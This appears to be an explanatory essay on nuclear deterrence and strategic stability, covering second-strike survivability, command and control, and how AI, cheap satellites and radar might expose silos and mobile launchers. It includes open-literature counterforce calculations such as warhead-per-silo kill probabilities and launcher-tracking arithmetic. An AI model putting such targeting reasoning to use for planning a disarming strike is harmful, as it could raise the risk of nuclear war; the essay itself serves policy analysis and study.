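# Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability under AI and Other Emerging Military Technologies

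## Nuclear deterrence and the forces behind it

Nuclear deterrence is the use of nuclear weapons to persuade an adversary not to take an action, above all not to attack. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. For each of them, deterrence depends on having enough weapons survive an attack for the state to retaliate, and on leaders having enough time and information to judge whether an attack is happening and decide well what to do. Analysts disagree about whether AI, cheap satellites, drones, missile defence and other new military technologies will weaken or strengthen these two conditions.

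### Denial, punishment and the second strike

A state can deter an adversary by making success unlikely (denial) or by making the consequences too severe (punishment). Minefields and air defences along a border deter by denial, while a threat to destroy the invader's cities in return deters by punishment. Schaub (2009) explains both in terms of expected value. The adversary compares the expected results of defiance and compliance, and the threat works if defiance comes out worse. Denial reduces the expected benefits of defiance, and punishment increases the expected harm.

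Suppose a government values a piece of territory at 100, thinks it has an 80 percent chance of seizing it, and expects to lose 20 in the fighting. Attacking is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60, compared with zero for not attacking. If the defender builds fortifications that cut the chance of success to 10 percent, attacking is worth 10 − 20 = −10. The defender could instead leave the border as it is and threaten retaliation that would inflict a loss of 1,000. Even if the attacker thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of retaliation, attacking is worth 80 − 20 − 100 = −40. A nuclear threat can therefore deter an attacker who doubts it will be carried out, because the damage would be so great.

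Even a one-in-ten chance of retaliation depends on the victim having both the will to retaliate and weapons left to do it with, and an attacker may doubt either. If the attacker can destroy all the weapons first, the chance of retaliation falls to zero and the threat loses its value, however large the arsenal was. This is why nuclear strategists care so much about second-strike capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a first strike is suicidal so long as both sides have that ability.

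Lalwani described three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. A state could find and destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, cut the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival still fired. Attacking an adversary's nuclear weapons and their command, as opposed to its cities, is called counterforce, and a first strike meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate effectively is called a disarming strike. The attacker could combine all three methods, since missile defences have fewer missiles to stop if few survive to be fired.

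### Why resolve came to matter more than numbers

Once both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can win a nuclear war in any useful sense, so it is puzzling that nuclear threats can settle disputes. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known explanation. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace summarised it in the same 80,000 Hours interview, saying that the "balance of nerves" decides such disputes more than the balance of power does. The side that cares more about the outcome, and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war for it, tends to prevail.

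Schelling argued that a flat threat to order a nuclear exchange is hard to believe, because no sane leader would deliberately destroy their own country. A leader can, however, credibly take steps that raise the chance of a war nobody has chosen, such as putting forces on alert or moving troops to where they may clash with the other side's. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. A crisis then becomes a contest in running risks, and the side that first finds the risk too high loses.

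Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and that state A values the disputed matter at 10 and state B values it at 50. A should give way once the chance of war passes 1 percent, since 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while B can hold on until 5 percent. Doubling A's arsenal would not change this, because A would still lose 1,000 in a war, whatever happened to B. Winter-Levy gives a similar real example. The American economy is around 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, yet there are firm limits to what Washington can force on Moscow over matters that Moscow cares about enough.

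The argument is weaker in practice because neither leader knows the other's breaking point, or perhaps their own, so both may take more risk than they would have accepted on reflection. It also assumes that war would remain ruinous for both sides. If A could destroy nearly all of B's weapons first, A's losses from war might fall from 1,000 to 100, and A could then tolerate a 10 percent risk of war, twice what B can. The balance of forces would then decide the crisis after all, possibly without any fighting. A technology that threatens second-strike capability therefore matters even if no government ever intends to use it for a disarming strike.

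### Silos, launchers, bombers and submarines

Governments protect their weapons by putting them in places that an attacker would have to deal with in different ways.

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds one missile. Satellites can see it, so it survives by being hard to destroy and by forcing the attacker to use at least one warhead on it. That trade looks poor for an attacker when each silo holds a single warhead, as all 400 American ones now do, and better when each holds several. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, point out that one incoming missile whose warheads can hit separate targets may destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. A government that fears this has a reason to fire back after its sensors report an attack but before the weapons land, a practice known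 as launch on warning.

Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry and fire a missile, and they survive by moving and hiding. Russia and China rely on them heavily. Crews can park them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and do not stay anywhere for long. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has none because the public would not tolerate nuclear missiles on its roads.

Bombers are the easiest to destroy on the ground, since they stand in the open at well-known airfields. They survive by taking off before an attack arrives or by scattering to other bases beforehand. A government can send bombers up as a signal and then call them back, which it cannot do with missiles. The United States plans to raise the number of its bases for nuclear-capable bombers from three to five, which would also give an attacker more targets to hit.

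Most specialists regard the nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine (SSBN), which carries nuclear-armed missiles, as the safest of the four. The area to search runs to tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and builders design the hull and machinery to be quiet. Winter-Levy notes that such submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. He says a single boat can carry at most 200 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda estimate that the twelve American boats that normally have missiles carry about 970 in total, or roughly 80 each. Even at that lower figure, one surviving boat could retaliate with enough warheads to defeat the purpose of a first strike. Communicating with a submarine is difficult, however, because seawater also blocks most radio.

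The table gives SIPRI's estimates for January 2026. "Stockpile" excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the rest are in storage.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Main basing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Silos, submarines, bombers; some bombs for fighter aircraft in Europe |
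| China | 620 | 34 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, a few bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | Submarines, fighter aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | Submarines only |
| India | 190 | 12 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, a small submarine force |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, probably submarine-launched cruise missiles |
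| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles |
| Total | 9,745 | 4,012 | |

Russia and the United States hold about 83 percent of the total. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on high alert. A small arsenal can still provide a robust deterrent. Britain, for example, keeps one submarine with about 40 warheads at sea at all times and relies on it staying undetected.

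These figures are less certain than they look. Official data on Russian and American deployments became even scarcer when the New START treaty expired in February 2026. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) say that only the American estimate rests on "real" numbers and that several of the others are highly uncertain.

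The uncertainty matters most for China, because its arsenal is growing fastest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) attributes about 221 of the 620 warheads to silo-based missiles, 288 to mobile launchers, 72 to submarines and 20 to bombers, with the remainder meant for missiles not yet in service. Nearly all of these warheads are probably stored apart from their launchers. That lowers the risk of an accident or an unauthorised launch, but it also means that crews would have to fetch and mount many of them before China could retaliate at full strength. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think such growth is feasible, though they cannot reproduce even the Pentagon's present count without assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They also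 note that American intelligence thought in 1984 that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate was still in the low 200s in 2020.

### Nuclear command and control

Weapons that survive an attack are of no use if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and communications that governments use to warn of attack, make decisions and transmit orders. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists five NC3 functions from the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, and they fit into four steps.

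The system must first warn of an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars later track the missile in flight. Officers then assess whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. Russia and the United States look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor before they believe a warning, and Kristensen and Korda think China is building a similar system. Next, somebody must decide how to respond. In the United States the president alone decides, conferring with advisers and choosing among plans that planners have prepared or adapted to the situation. Finally, the system must transmit the order to the crews in a form they can recognise as genuine, perhaps after nuclear explosions have wrecked part of the network.

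American officials summarize the requirements as the "always/never" rule: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. These requirements conflict. Giving more people launch authority makes retaliation more certain if the capital is destroyed, but it also raises the risk of a mistaken launch in peacetime.

### The kinds of AI involved

In late 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved mathematical conjectures that had stood open for generations, and they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recounts a July warning from leading technologists that they could be close to automating AI research itself. These abilities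 do not translate directly into finding a submarine, and much confusion comes from treating "AI" as one thing when quite different tools affect different parts of deterrence.

Pattern recognition is the tool that matters for survivability. Software learns from images, radar returns or sound recordings to pick out a launcher under netting or a faint engine noise, and it can combine readings from many instruments. For finding submarines, Winter-Levy mentions sonar, sensors that detect magnetic disturbances, and satellite radar that might spot slight wakes on the surface. Similar software can help a defender recognise an incoming attack. Both uses depend on the sensors, because software cannot recover a signal that they did not record.

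Decision aids affect the other condition, time and information. They merge reports, predict what an enemy may do and rank possible responses. According to Hays, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association worries that commanders under pressure will overlook options missing from an algorithm's list. It also worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

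Secrecy makes it hard to tell how much AI is already used in nuclear command. Kristensen and Korda report that it is generally assumed to do mainly support work there, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring of forces. The Arms Control Association describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to build AI into their command systems, which suggests that even if its role is modest today, it won't stay that way.

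Autonomous vehicles are drones that steer themselves in the air, on land or at sea. They can carry sensors and weapons where crews would be too few or too exposed, and a large enough fleet of underwater drones might in principle follow submarines. Winter-Levy doubts that they can do this yet, because most underwater drones lack endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances.

Language models are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise, write and plan. The agents described above are built on them. In a military headquarters, a language model could also serve as a decision aid, for example by condensing intelligence reports or drafting options for a commander. It would be dangerous if it gave wrong answers in fluent, confident prose.

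The use of AI in weapons research is the hardest to judge. Even when AI isn't part of a weapon, it shortens the time engineers need to design a better sensor, interceptor or cyber tool, and it might come up with detection methods that nobody has thought of yet. Lalwani and Winter-Levy are confident in submarines and mobile launchers in large part because of countermeasures. A state that learns of a new way to find its forces can jam it, use decoys or change how those forces operate. These countermeasures take time, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that very fast progress on one side could leave the other too little time to respond.

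## What strategic stability means

Schelling recalls in his foreword to *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) that nuclear strategists took the word "stable" from elementary physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance. Between nuclear rivals, the disturbance may be a crisis, a false alarm or a new weapon. The balance is stable if neither side then feels much pressure to strike first or build up its forces.

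The idea grew out of a worry that American bombers could be destroyed on the ground. In the early 1950s the US Air Force planned to move them to overseas bases at the start of a crisis, where they would be parked close together and near their fuel. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that 120 Soviet atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers there. A president who knew this had a strong reason to launch first, and Eisenhower's war plans called for doing so if he had enough warning of a Soviet attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) considered what would happen if both sides were this exposed. He compared them to gunfighters in a Western, where whoever draws first wins, so waiting is reckless even for someone who would rather not fight.

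Schelling turned this into a theory. A government may attack mainly because it fears that the other side is about to, and the other side may have the same fear for the same reason. He concluded that weapons that can only kill people are less dangerous to the balance than weapons that can destroy the other side's missiles, because only the second kind give an advantage to whoever strikes first. It follows that each side is safer when its rival's weapons are safe from attack. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary in the 1960s, told the Senate he was pleased to see the Soviet Union protecting its missiles. When some senators asked why he didn't prefer them vulnerable, he answered that Moscow would consider attacking only if it feared an American first strike.

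### Narrow and wide senses

Christopher Ford, who contributed an essay to the 2013 collection, later remarked in New Paradigms Forum's *USIP's Clarion Call on Strategic Stability* that the book probably contained as many definitions of strategic stability as it had authors. James Acton's chapter describes three senses of the term distinguished by Edward Warner, an American arms control negotiator. In the narrowest sense, strategic stability means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. In a wider sense, it means that nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all. In the widest sense, it means that a region or the world enjoys peaceful and harmonious relations.

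In the narrow sense, strategic stability combines crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that neither side feels pressure to strike first in a crisis for fear of being struck. Arms-race stability means that neither feels pressure to build up its forces out of the same fear. Some writers also use the term first-strike stability, which depends only on the forces themselves, including how hard the silos are, how accurate the missiles are and how well the defences work. Crisis stability also depends on panic, bad advice and misread signals, so it can fail even when the forces alone give neither side a reason to strike first.

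Acton treats crisis and arms-race instability as the same thing at different speeds. A state that fears an attack on its weapons can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them over a few months, or build more over years. China's defence minister Lin Biao put its weapons on alert in October 1969, when he thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, it seems partly because he had learned early that year that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis the summer before. Acton calls a relationship stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its forces in any of these ways because the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

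Measures that improve stability in one situation can undermine it in another. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War*, point out that the threat of overwhelming and automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack in peacetime. In a crisis, when both sides are moving forces to send signals, the same arrangement could turn a misunderstanding into a war.

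Elbridge Colby thinks the narrow sense neglects the importance of nuclear weapons in deterring conventional attacks. If no state would ever use nuclear weapons first, a state with the stronger army could attack its neighbours without much nuclear risk. The United States has promised to defend dozens of allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and Colby wants that threat to keep deterring attacks. He therefore calls a situation stable if no party has an incentive to use nuclear weapons except to defend its vital interests in extreme circumstances. He concedes that these terms have no precise boundaries. This is a serious problem because two governments fighting over the same island could each believe that the exception applied to them.

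Acton keeps the definition narrow because different dangers need different remedies. If a state might strike because it fears losing its nuclear weapons, the remedies are to make them harder to destroy, improve warning and keep lines of communication open. If it might strike because it is losing a conventional war, these measures don't help much. The distinction matters for AI, which could find missile launchers and could also help an army win a land battle. Both uses might raise the risk of nuclear war, but for different reasons, which would be hard to tell apart under a definition that covers every motive for nuclear use.

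### Critics, and Russian and Chinese usage

By 1988 Wohlstetter had turned against the concept of strategic stability, which he had helped to create. He and Stephen Prowse objected that it treats mistaken fear of attack as the main reason countries go to war. Walton and Gray make a similar complaint, citing the events of 1989. The nuclear balance had barely changed since the year before, yet Soviet power in Eastern Europe was collapsing and nobody could safely predict how Moscow would react. Walton and Gray would keep the term but make it cover politics, economics and leadership as well as weapons. David Yost adds that Soviet leaders never accepted mutual vulnerability as a goal and went on building missiles long after they had a secure second-strike capability.

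Acton replies that strategic stability was never a general theory of why wars start. Whatever brings two governments to the edge of war, it is better that neither feels it must fire first. That seems right, though it also means that a stable nuclear balance does not guarantee peace.

Other strategists accept the concept but do not want stability. During the Cold War, some Americans argued that Moscow would be less likely to invade Western Europe if it believed the United States could fight a nuclear war and survive fairly intact. Their successors worry that the leader of a small nuclear state, facing defeat and overthrow, might use a nuclear weapon in desperation, and they want Washington to be able to destroy that state's arsenal first. They admit that a frightened adversary may put its weapons on a hair trigger, but they think the gain in deterrence outweighs that danger, though nobody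 has measured either.

Washington and Moscow first agreed on how to use the term in a joint statement of June 1990, according to PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), but have used it differently since. American documents mostly use the narrow sense. In 2011 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, refused further nuclear cuts until negotiators dealt with every factor affecting strategic stability, among which he counted missile defence, long-range non-nuclear weapons and imbalances in conventional forces. Missile defence and long-range non-nuclear weapons fit the narrow sense because they could threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, but conventional imbalances fit only a wider one.

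Russian thinking about deterrence is broader too. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) describes what Russian doctrine calls "strategic deterrence" as a continuous effort, in peace and in war, to influence an adversary by military and non-military means. It is more coercive than the Western idea, so a step that Moscow intends as deterrence may look in the West like preparation for an attack. Zatsepina worries that software designed around one side's assumptions will make such misreadings more likely.

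Chinese writers often treat balance and symmetry as part of what stability means. Li Bin and Nie Hongyi argued in 2008 that the classic concept did not apply directly to relations between China and the United States, because the two were so unequal. Chinese officials nevertheless kept calling for "international strategic stability" without making clear what they meant. China's arsenal has grown a great deal since 2008, although its 620 warheads are still about a sixth of the American stockpile. If stability requires symmetry, Beijing could see a build-up as a step towards stability even when Washington sees it as an arms race.

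### Fear as a reason to strike

A simple model captures the gunfighters' problem. Let F be the loss a government expects if it strikes first, S the loss if the other side does, and q the chance it gives to the other side attacking. Striking costs F for certain. Waiting costs S with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is qS. Striking looks better when

q > F/S.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader expects a loss S of 100 if the other side strikes first, and a loss F from retaliation if the leader strikes first. If much of the other side's arsenal would survive a first strike, F might be 60, and striking would make sense only if the leader thought an attack more than 60 percent likely. If new sensors exposed most of the other side's launchers, F might fall to 20 and the threshold to 20 percent. Striking would then make sense even on a doubtful radar warning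 that led the leader to put the chance of attack at 30 percent.

A state's estimate of the chance that the other side will attack, q, is partly a guess about the other side's fears. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether two rational players could reason their way into war, each raising its estimate because of what the other must be thinking. Suppose state A sees a 15 percent chance that B will attack for reasons of its own, and A's threshold for striking first is 20 percent. A waits. Then A realizes that B must be worrying about A, and adds 10 percentage points for the chance that B will strike out of that worry. The total is now 25 percent, so A strikes. If A's threshold were 60 percent, it would still wait.

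Real leaders have more than two options. They can also scatter their launchers, send bombers into the air or telephone the other side. Most would probably find it much harder to start a nuclear war than to risk one. The thresholds in the example are therefore probably too low. Acton also thinks a frightened government would more plausibly use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than attempt a large strike on the opponent's arsenal. He wrote in 2013 that, in a conflict with the United States, only Russia had anything close to the forces needed for such a large strike.

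### The odds of a disarming strike

How far F can fall depends on how much of the other side's arsenal a first strike would destroy. If the attacker destroys each of n targets with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is p^n. When p is 0.95, that chance is 60 percent for 10 targets and 0.6 percent for 100. A 60 percent chance of destroying all 100 would require a p of about 0.995.

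Large numbers therefore protect the defender. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, argued that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice to cut arsenals. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker would need 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to 100 survivors, 800 to do the same to a force of 400, and 2,400 for a force of 800. Two rivals with 200 missiles each are thus on the verge of being able to disarm each other, while two with 800 each are far from it.

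The weakness of p^n is that it assumes each target's destruction is independent of the others'. An attacker may rely on one detection method for every launcher, and the method may work on all of them or on none. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of exposing all 100 targets and a 5 percent chance of exposing none. The chance of destroying any given target is still 95 percent, but the chance of destroying them all rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent. However, a failed strike leaves all 100 weapons intact instead of about five.

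Real cases probably lie in between. For example, there might be a 10 percent chance that the defender's decoys are good enough to cut p to 0.59, with p otherwise at 0.99. On average, p is still 0.95. The attacker then destroys everything 33 percent of the time, and about 41 weapons survive if the decoys work. So p^n makes the defender look safer than it is whenever the attacker's failures have a common cause. A defender can respond by basing its weapons in several ways. If an attacker needs separate methods for silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and each has a 70 percent chance of working against its whole class, all three will work only 34 percent of the time.

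An attacker also cannot rehearse the full attack, so it has no good way to learn whether the chance of a failure common to the whole strike is 5 percent or 50. Firing more missiles would not remove that doubt. Lalwani raised this on the 80,000 Hours podcast by asking whether the president would simply believe someone who said that an AI system knows, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are.

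Lalwani and Winter-Levy identify three routes to undermining retaliation: destroying the weapons, disabling command, and intercepting missiles. Strategists call destroying every weapon a "splendid first strike", but an attacker that uses all three routes can combine partial successes. For example, if a strike destroys 90 percent of a 200-warhead arsenal, 20 warheads remain. If the launch order fails to reach half of those, 10 remain usable, and if defences stop half of these, five get through. An attacker relying on destruction alone would have to destroy 97.5 percent of the arsenal for the same result.

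Five nuclear warheads could still destroy five cities. The steps can also fail together or provoke a response. For example, a government that expects an attack on its command system may authorize local commanders to fire without further orders, so cutting communications would not stop them. Analysts disagree about how far any state could get with each step.

### What a strike would have to gain

Even if a disarming strike would probably work, an attacker has to ask whether the prize justifies the risk. Let π be the chance of complete success, V the value of the prize, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of mounting the attack. The attacker pays I in either case, so the expected value is πV − (1 − π)D − I. Setting this to zero gives the break-even prize:

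V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 1,000 and I is 10, which are again invented numbers, the prize must be worth at least 63 to justify a strike with a 95 percent chance of success. With 10 independent targets, the chance of success falls to 60 percent and the prize must be worth about 680. With 100 targets, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the prize must be worth about 167,000. A government that values a disputed territory at 100 would need to be about 92 percent sure of success to justify a strike on these terms.

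Under the formula, the attacker either wins the prize and suffers no retaliation, or wins nothing and suffers the full 1,000 units of damage. Suppose instead that each of 100 weapons would do 10 units of damage if it survived, and that the attacker gets the prize however many survive. On average five survive, so the expected damage is 50, and the break-even prize falls from 167,000 to 60. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how leaders think about losing a few cities. Winter-Levy takes the all-or-nothing view when he says that one escaped submarine would probably deprive the attacker of any meaningful victory. A leader willing to lose some cities would be much harder to deter.

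The formula also assigns a value of zero to not attacking. But a leader who expects to be attacked anyway would count the harm avoided by striking first as part of the prize, so a crisis can make a strike look worthwhile even when there is little else to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses similar elements to model the race to build advanced AI, where both sides would suffer a catastrophe caused by either.

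### Capabilities that may not exist

An attacker needs to be nearly certain that a disarming strike will work, whereas a defender has reason to act on much weaker evidence. With the numbers above, a tracking system that has a 30 percent chance of working would justify an attack only if the prize were worth nearly 2,400. But a government that sees a 30 percent chance of losing its whole deterrent will probably respond. It cannot see how confident its rival is, and the rival may be overconfident. So it may build more weapons, disperse them or prepare to launch on warning, even if the tracking system does not work.

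Geist and Lohn drew on three RAND workshops in May and June 2017, where nuclear specialists and AI researchers considered how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Participants broadly agreed that AI could badly damage stability but disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn sorted their opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought that finding and tracking an enemy's launchers would remain too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought that a system that barely worked, or only seemed to work, would be enough to frighten a rival into striking first or building more weapons. "Subversionists" stressed how easily an adversary can fool machine learning. A state can feel safer if it trusts its ability to fool a tracking system, but it may be tempted to attack if it thinks it can fool an early-warning system.

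RAND's earlier modelling of mobile launchers suggests why a system for finding them might help an attacker without being decisive. A launcher can drive away while a missile is on its way, so even an attacker who knew the launcher's exact position when firing would need three to five submarine-launched warheads, or weapons fired from close by, to be confident of destroying it. Better image recognition does not change that, but it could still improve an attacker's chances enough to alarm Russia and China, which rely heavily on such launchers.

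Geist and Lohn see signs that Russia was already reacting to fear of what the United States might become able to do. It had gone back to building large silo-based missiles with several warheads each, which make sense mainly if Russia intends to fire them before they are hit, and it was developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone to get around American defences. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Russia was also worried about missile defence, and Geist and Lohn infer its motives largely from Russian military writing and the weapons themselves.

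The forecast still has 14 years to run, but AI has already advanced faster than most of the workshop participants seem to have expected. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable that AI might beat people at parts of military wargames by 2040, and reported that most AI experts did not regard superintelligence as imminent. Both expectations look cautious given what today's agents can do and the recent warning that AI research may soon be automated. Two of the political scenarios the workshops considered have also partly come true. New START has lapsed and China is expanding its arsenal, although Russia has not gained the large advantage that one scenario assumed.

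Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says that it is too early to measure AI's effect on nuclear stability because militaries are still at an early stage of bringing it into the nuclear domain. He expects the effect to change over time because people tend to overestimate a new technology and stop checking it for errors, then later may trust it less than it deserves. The RAND participants likewise thought the most dangerous period would come just after a new capability appeared.

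Horowitz considers states' confidence in their own second-strike capability the most important variable. The more confident they are, the less reason they have to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems, such as letting software speed up the response to a warning. If he is right, exaggerated claims about tracking launchers or submarines could do damage well before anyone can track them, by persuading the other side to automate in haste. Such claims are also harder to dismiss than they were in 2018, because AI has since done many things that experts thought were far off, and a government that cannot inspect its rival's system may reasonably wonder whether it can now track these weapons too.

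## Survivability of missiles on land

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that governments are finding it harder to protect their nuclear weapons from a first strike. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Governments keep nuclear weapons safe by hardening them, hiding them and building a lot of them.
2. Missiles are now accurate enough to destroy hardened silos reliably.
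3. Better sensors and data processing are making hidden and moving weapons easier to find.
4. Arsenals are much smaller than in the Cold War, so an attacker has fewer targets.
5. Arsenals are therefore becoming more vulnerable, especially those of states with richer and more advanced rivals.

Lieber and Press's conclusion describes a trend, and they accept that a state with enough money can still keep its forces safe. Their premise that arsenals have shrunk is true of the United States and Russia but not of China. Most of the dispute is about sensors, where the evidence is much weaker than it is on accuracy.

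### Accuracy against silos

A silo can protect its missile from a nuclear explosion nearby but not from one almost on top of it, so the missile's survival depends heavily on the accuracy of the attacking warheads. The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable, the radius around the target within which half the warheads land. Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, puts it at 183 metres for the most advanced American missile of the mid-1980s. Better guidance had cut it to between 90 and 120 metres by 2010. Since then, fuzes that adjust the height of the explosion have made warheads as effective against silos as a further cut to about 60 metres would have.

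Press calculates that two Minuteman warheads had a 79 percent chance of destroying a hardened Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 percent chance today, even without the new fuzes. Submarine-launched missiles have improved more. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's own summary of their 2017 article, gives a single warhead a 9 percent chance in 1985 and about 90 percent now. Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017) reported the modern figure as 80 percent, perhaps because it included missiles that fail in flight. Two warheads that each work 80 percent of the time give 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent, the same as Press's figure for Minuteman. If he calculated his figure this way, nearly every warhead that arrives now destroys its silo, so further accuracy would add little and a third warhead would add more.

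Planners used to avoid sending more than two warheads at a silo, because one explosion can destroy or deflect the next warhead to arrive, a problem called fratricide. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains why accuracy largely removes this problem. A warhead that misses explodes without destroying the silo and may also wreck the warhead behind it. An accurate warhead either destroys the silo, so the next one isn't needed, or breaks down on the way and never explodes, so it can't harm the next one.

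Suppose an attacker faces 200 silos, each warhead has a 20 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent. Two warheads per silo would leave eight silos standing on average, three would leave between one and two, and four would probably leave none. Three per silo would take 600 warheads, about a third of what the United States deploys, and would have only about a 20 percent chance of destroying every silo (0.992^200). The Belfer Center summary says that plausible strikes could eliminate 200 silos, which is fair if it means nearly all of them.

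Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, so an attacker who halves the miss distance needs only one-eighth of the yield. Press says that American accuracy has doubled twice since 1985, which would cut the required yield to one sixty-fourth, but the fall in miss distance he reports, from 183 to 60 metres, would cut it to about one twenty-eighth. With either reduction, a strike on silos would kill far fewer people nearby, and exploding the warheads in the air would create little fallout. A leader might then find such a strike easier to order.

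The premise about silos therefore holds, and AI has little to do with it, since satellites located the silos long ago. But it depends on the attacker's missiles working as well in a salvo of hundreds as in single tests, and nobody has launched a salvo that large. The defender can also fire its missiles before they are hit, or leave some silos empty so that the attacker wastes warheads on them.

### Finding a mobile launcher

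To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it continuously, send its location to a weapon, and hit it before it moves too far. If each of these five steps works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the attack succeeds 59 percent of the time.

Cheap satellites have helped most with detection. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares two generations of commercial imaging satellites. The French SPOT satellites, first launched in 1986, cost $200 million each, weighed 1,800 kg and had a resolution of 10 metres. SkySats, operated by the company Planet, cost less than $5 million each, weigh 110 kg and have a resolution of half a metre. Launch costs have also fallen, from about $65,000 per kilogram to low orbit on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.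 Two SPOT satellites could photograph a given place once a day, while Planet's 21 SkySats can do so six times a day on average, and the company plans to raise that to 30.

If satellites passed over thirty times a day, the gap between passes would still average 48 minutes, long enough for a launcher moving at 40 km/h to travel 32 km. Cameras also need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and over land both conditions are met only about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four would have been visible from a satellite at once less than 1 percent of the time. They conclude that even continuous camera coverage should not pose a significant threat to nuclear forces.

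Radar is a more serious threat because it works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar builds a sharp image of the ground from echoes collected as the satellite moves, and is suited to finding parked vehicles. Another kind of radar detects moving vehicles by the slight shift in the frequency of their echoes, but loses them when they stop. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites for following mobile launchers. The system would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, at roughly $1 billion per additional satellite.

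The Finnish company ICEYE now makes radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, about a hundredth of the price of the 2007 design. Each one can survey only about a hundredth as much ground, so matching the coverage of one satellite of the 2007 design would take about a hundred of them, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The saving per square kilometre is therefore modest. However, having many satellites shortens the gaps between visits, and Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small ones could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

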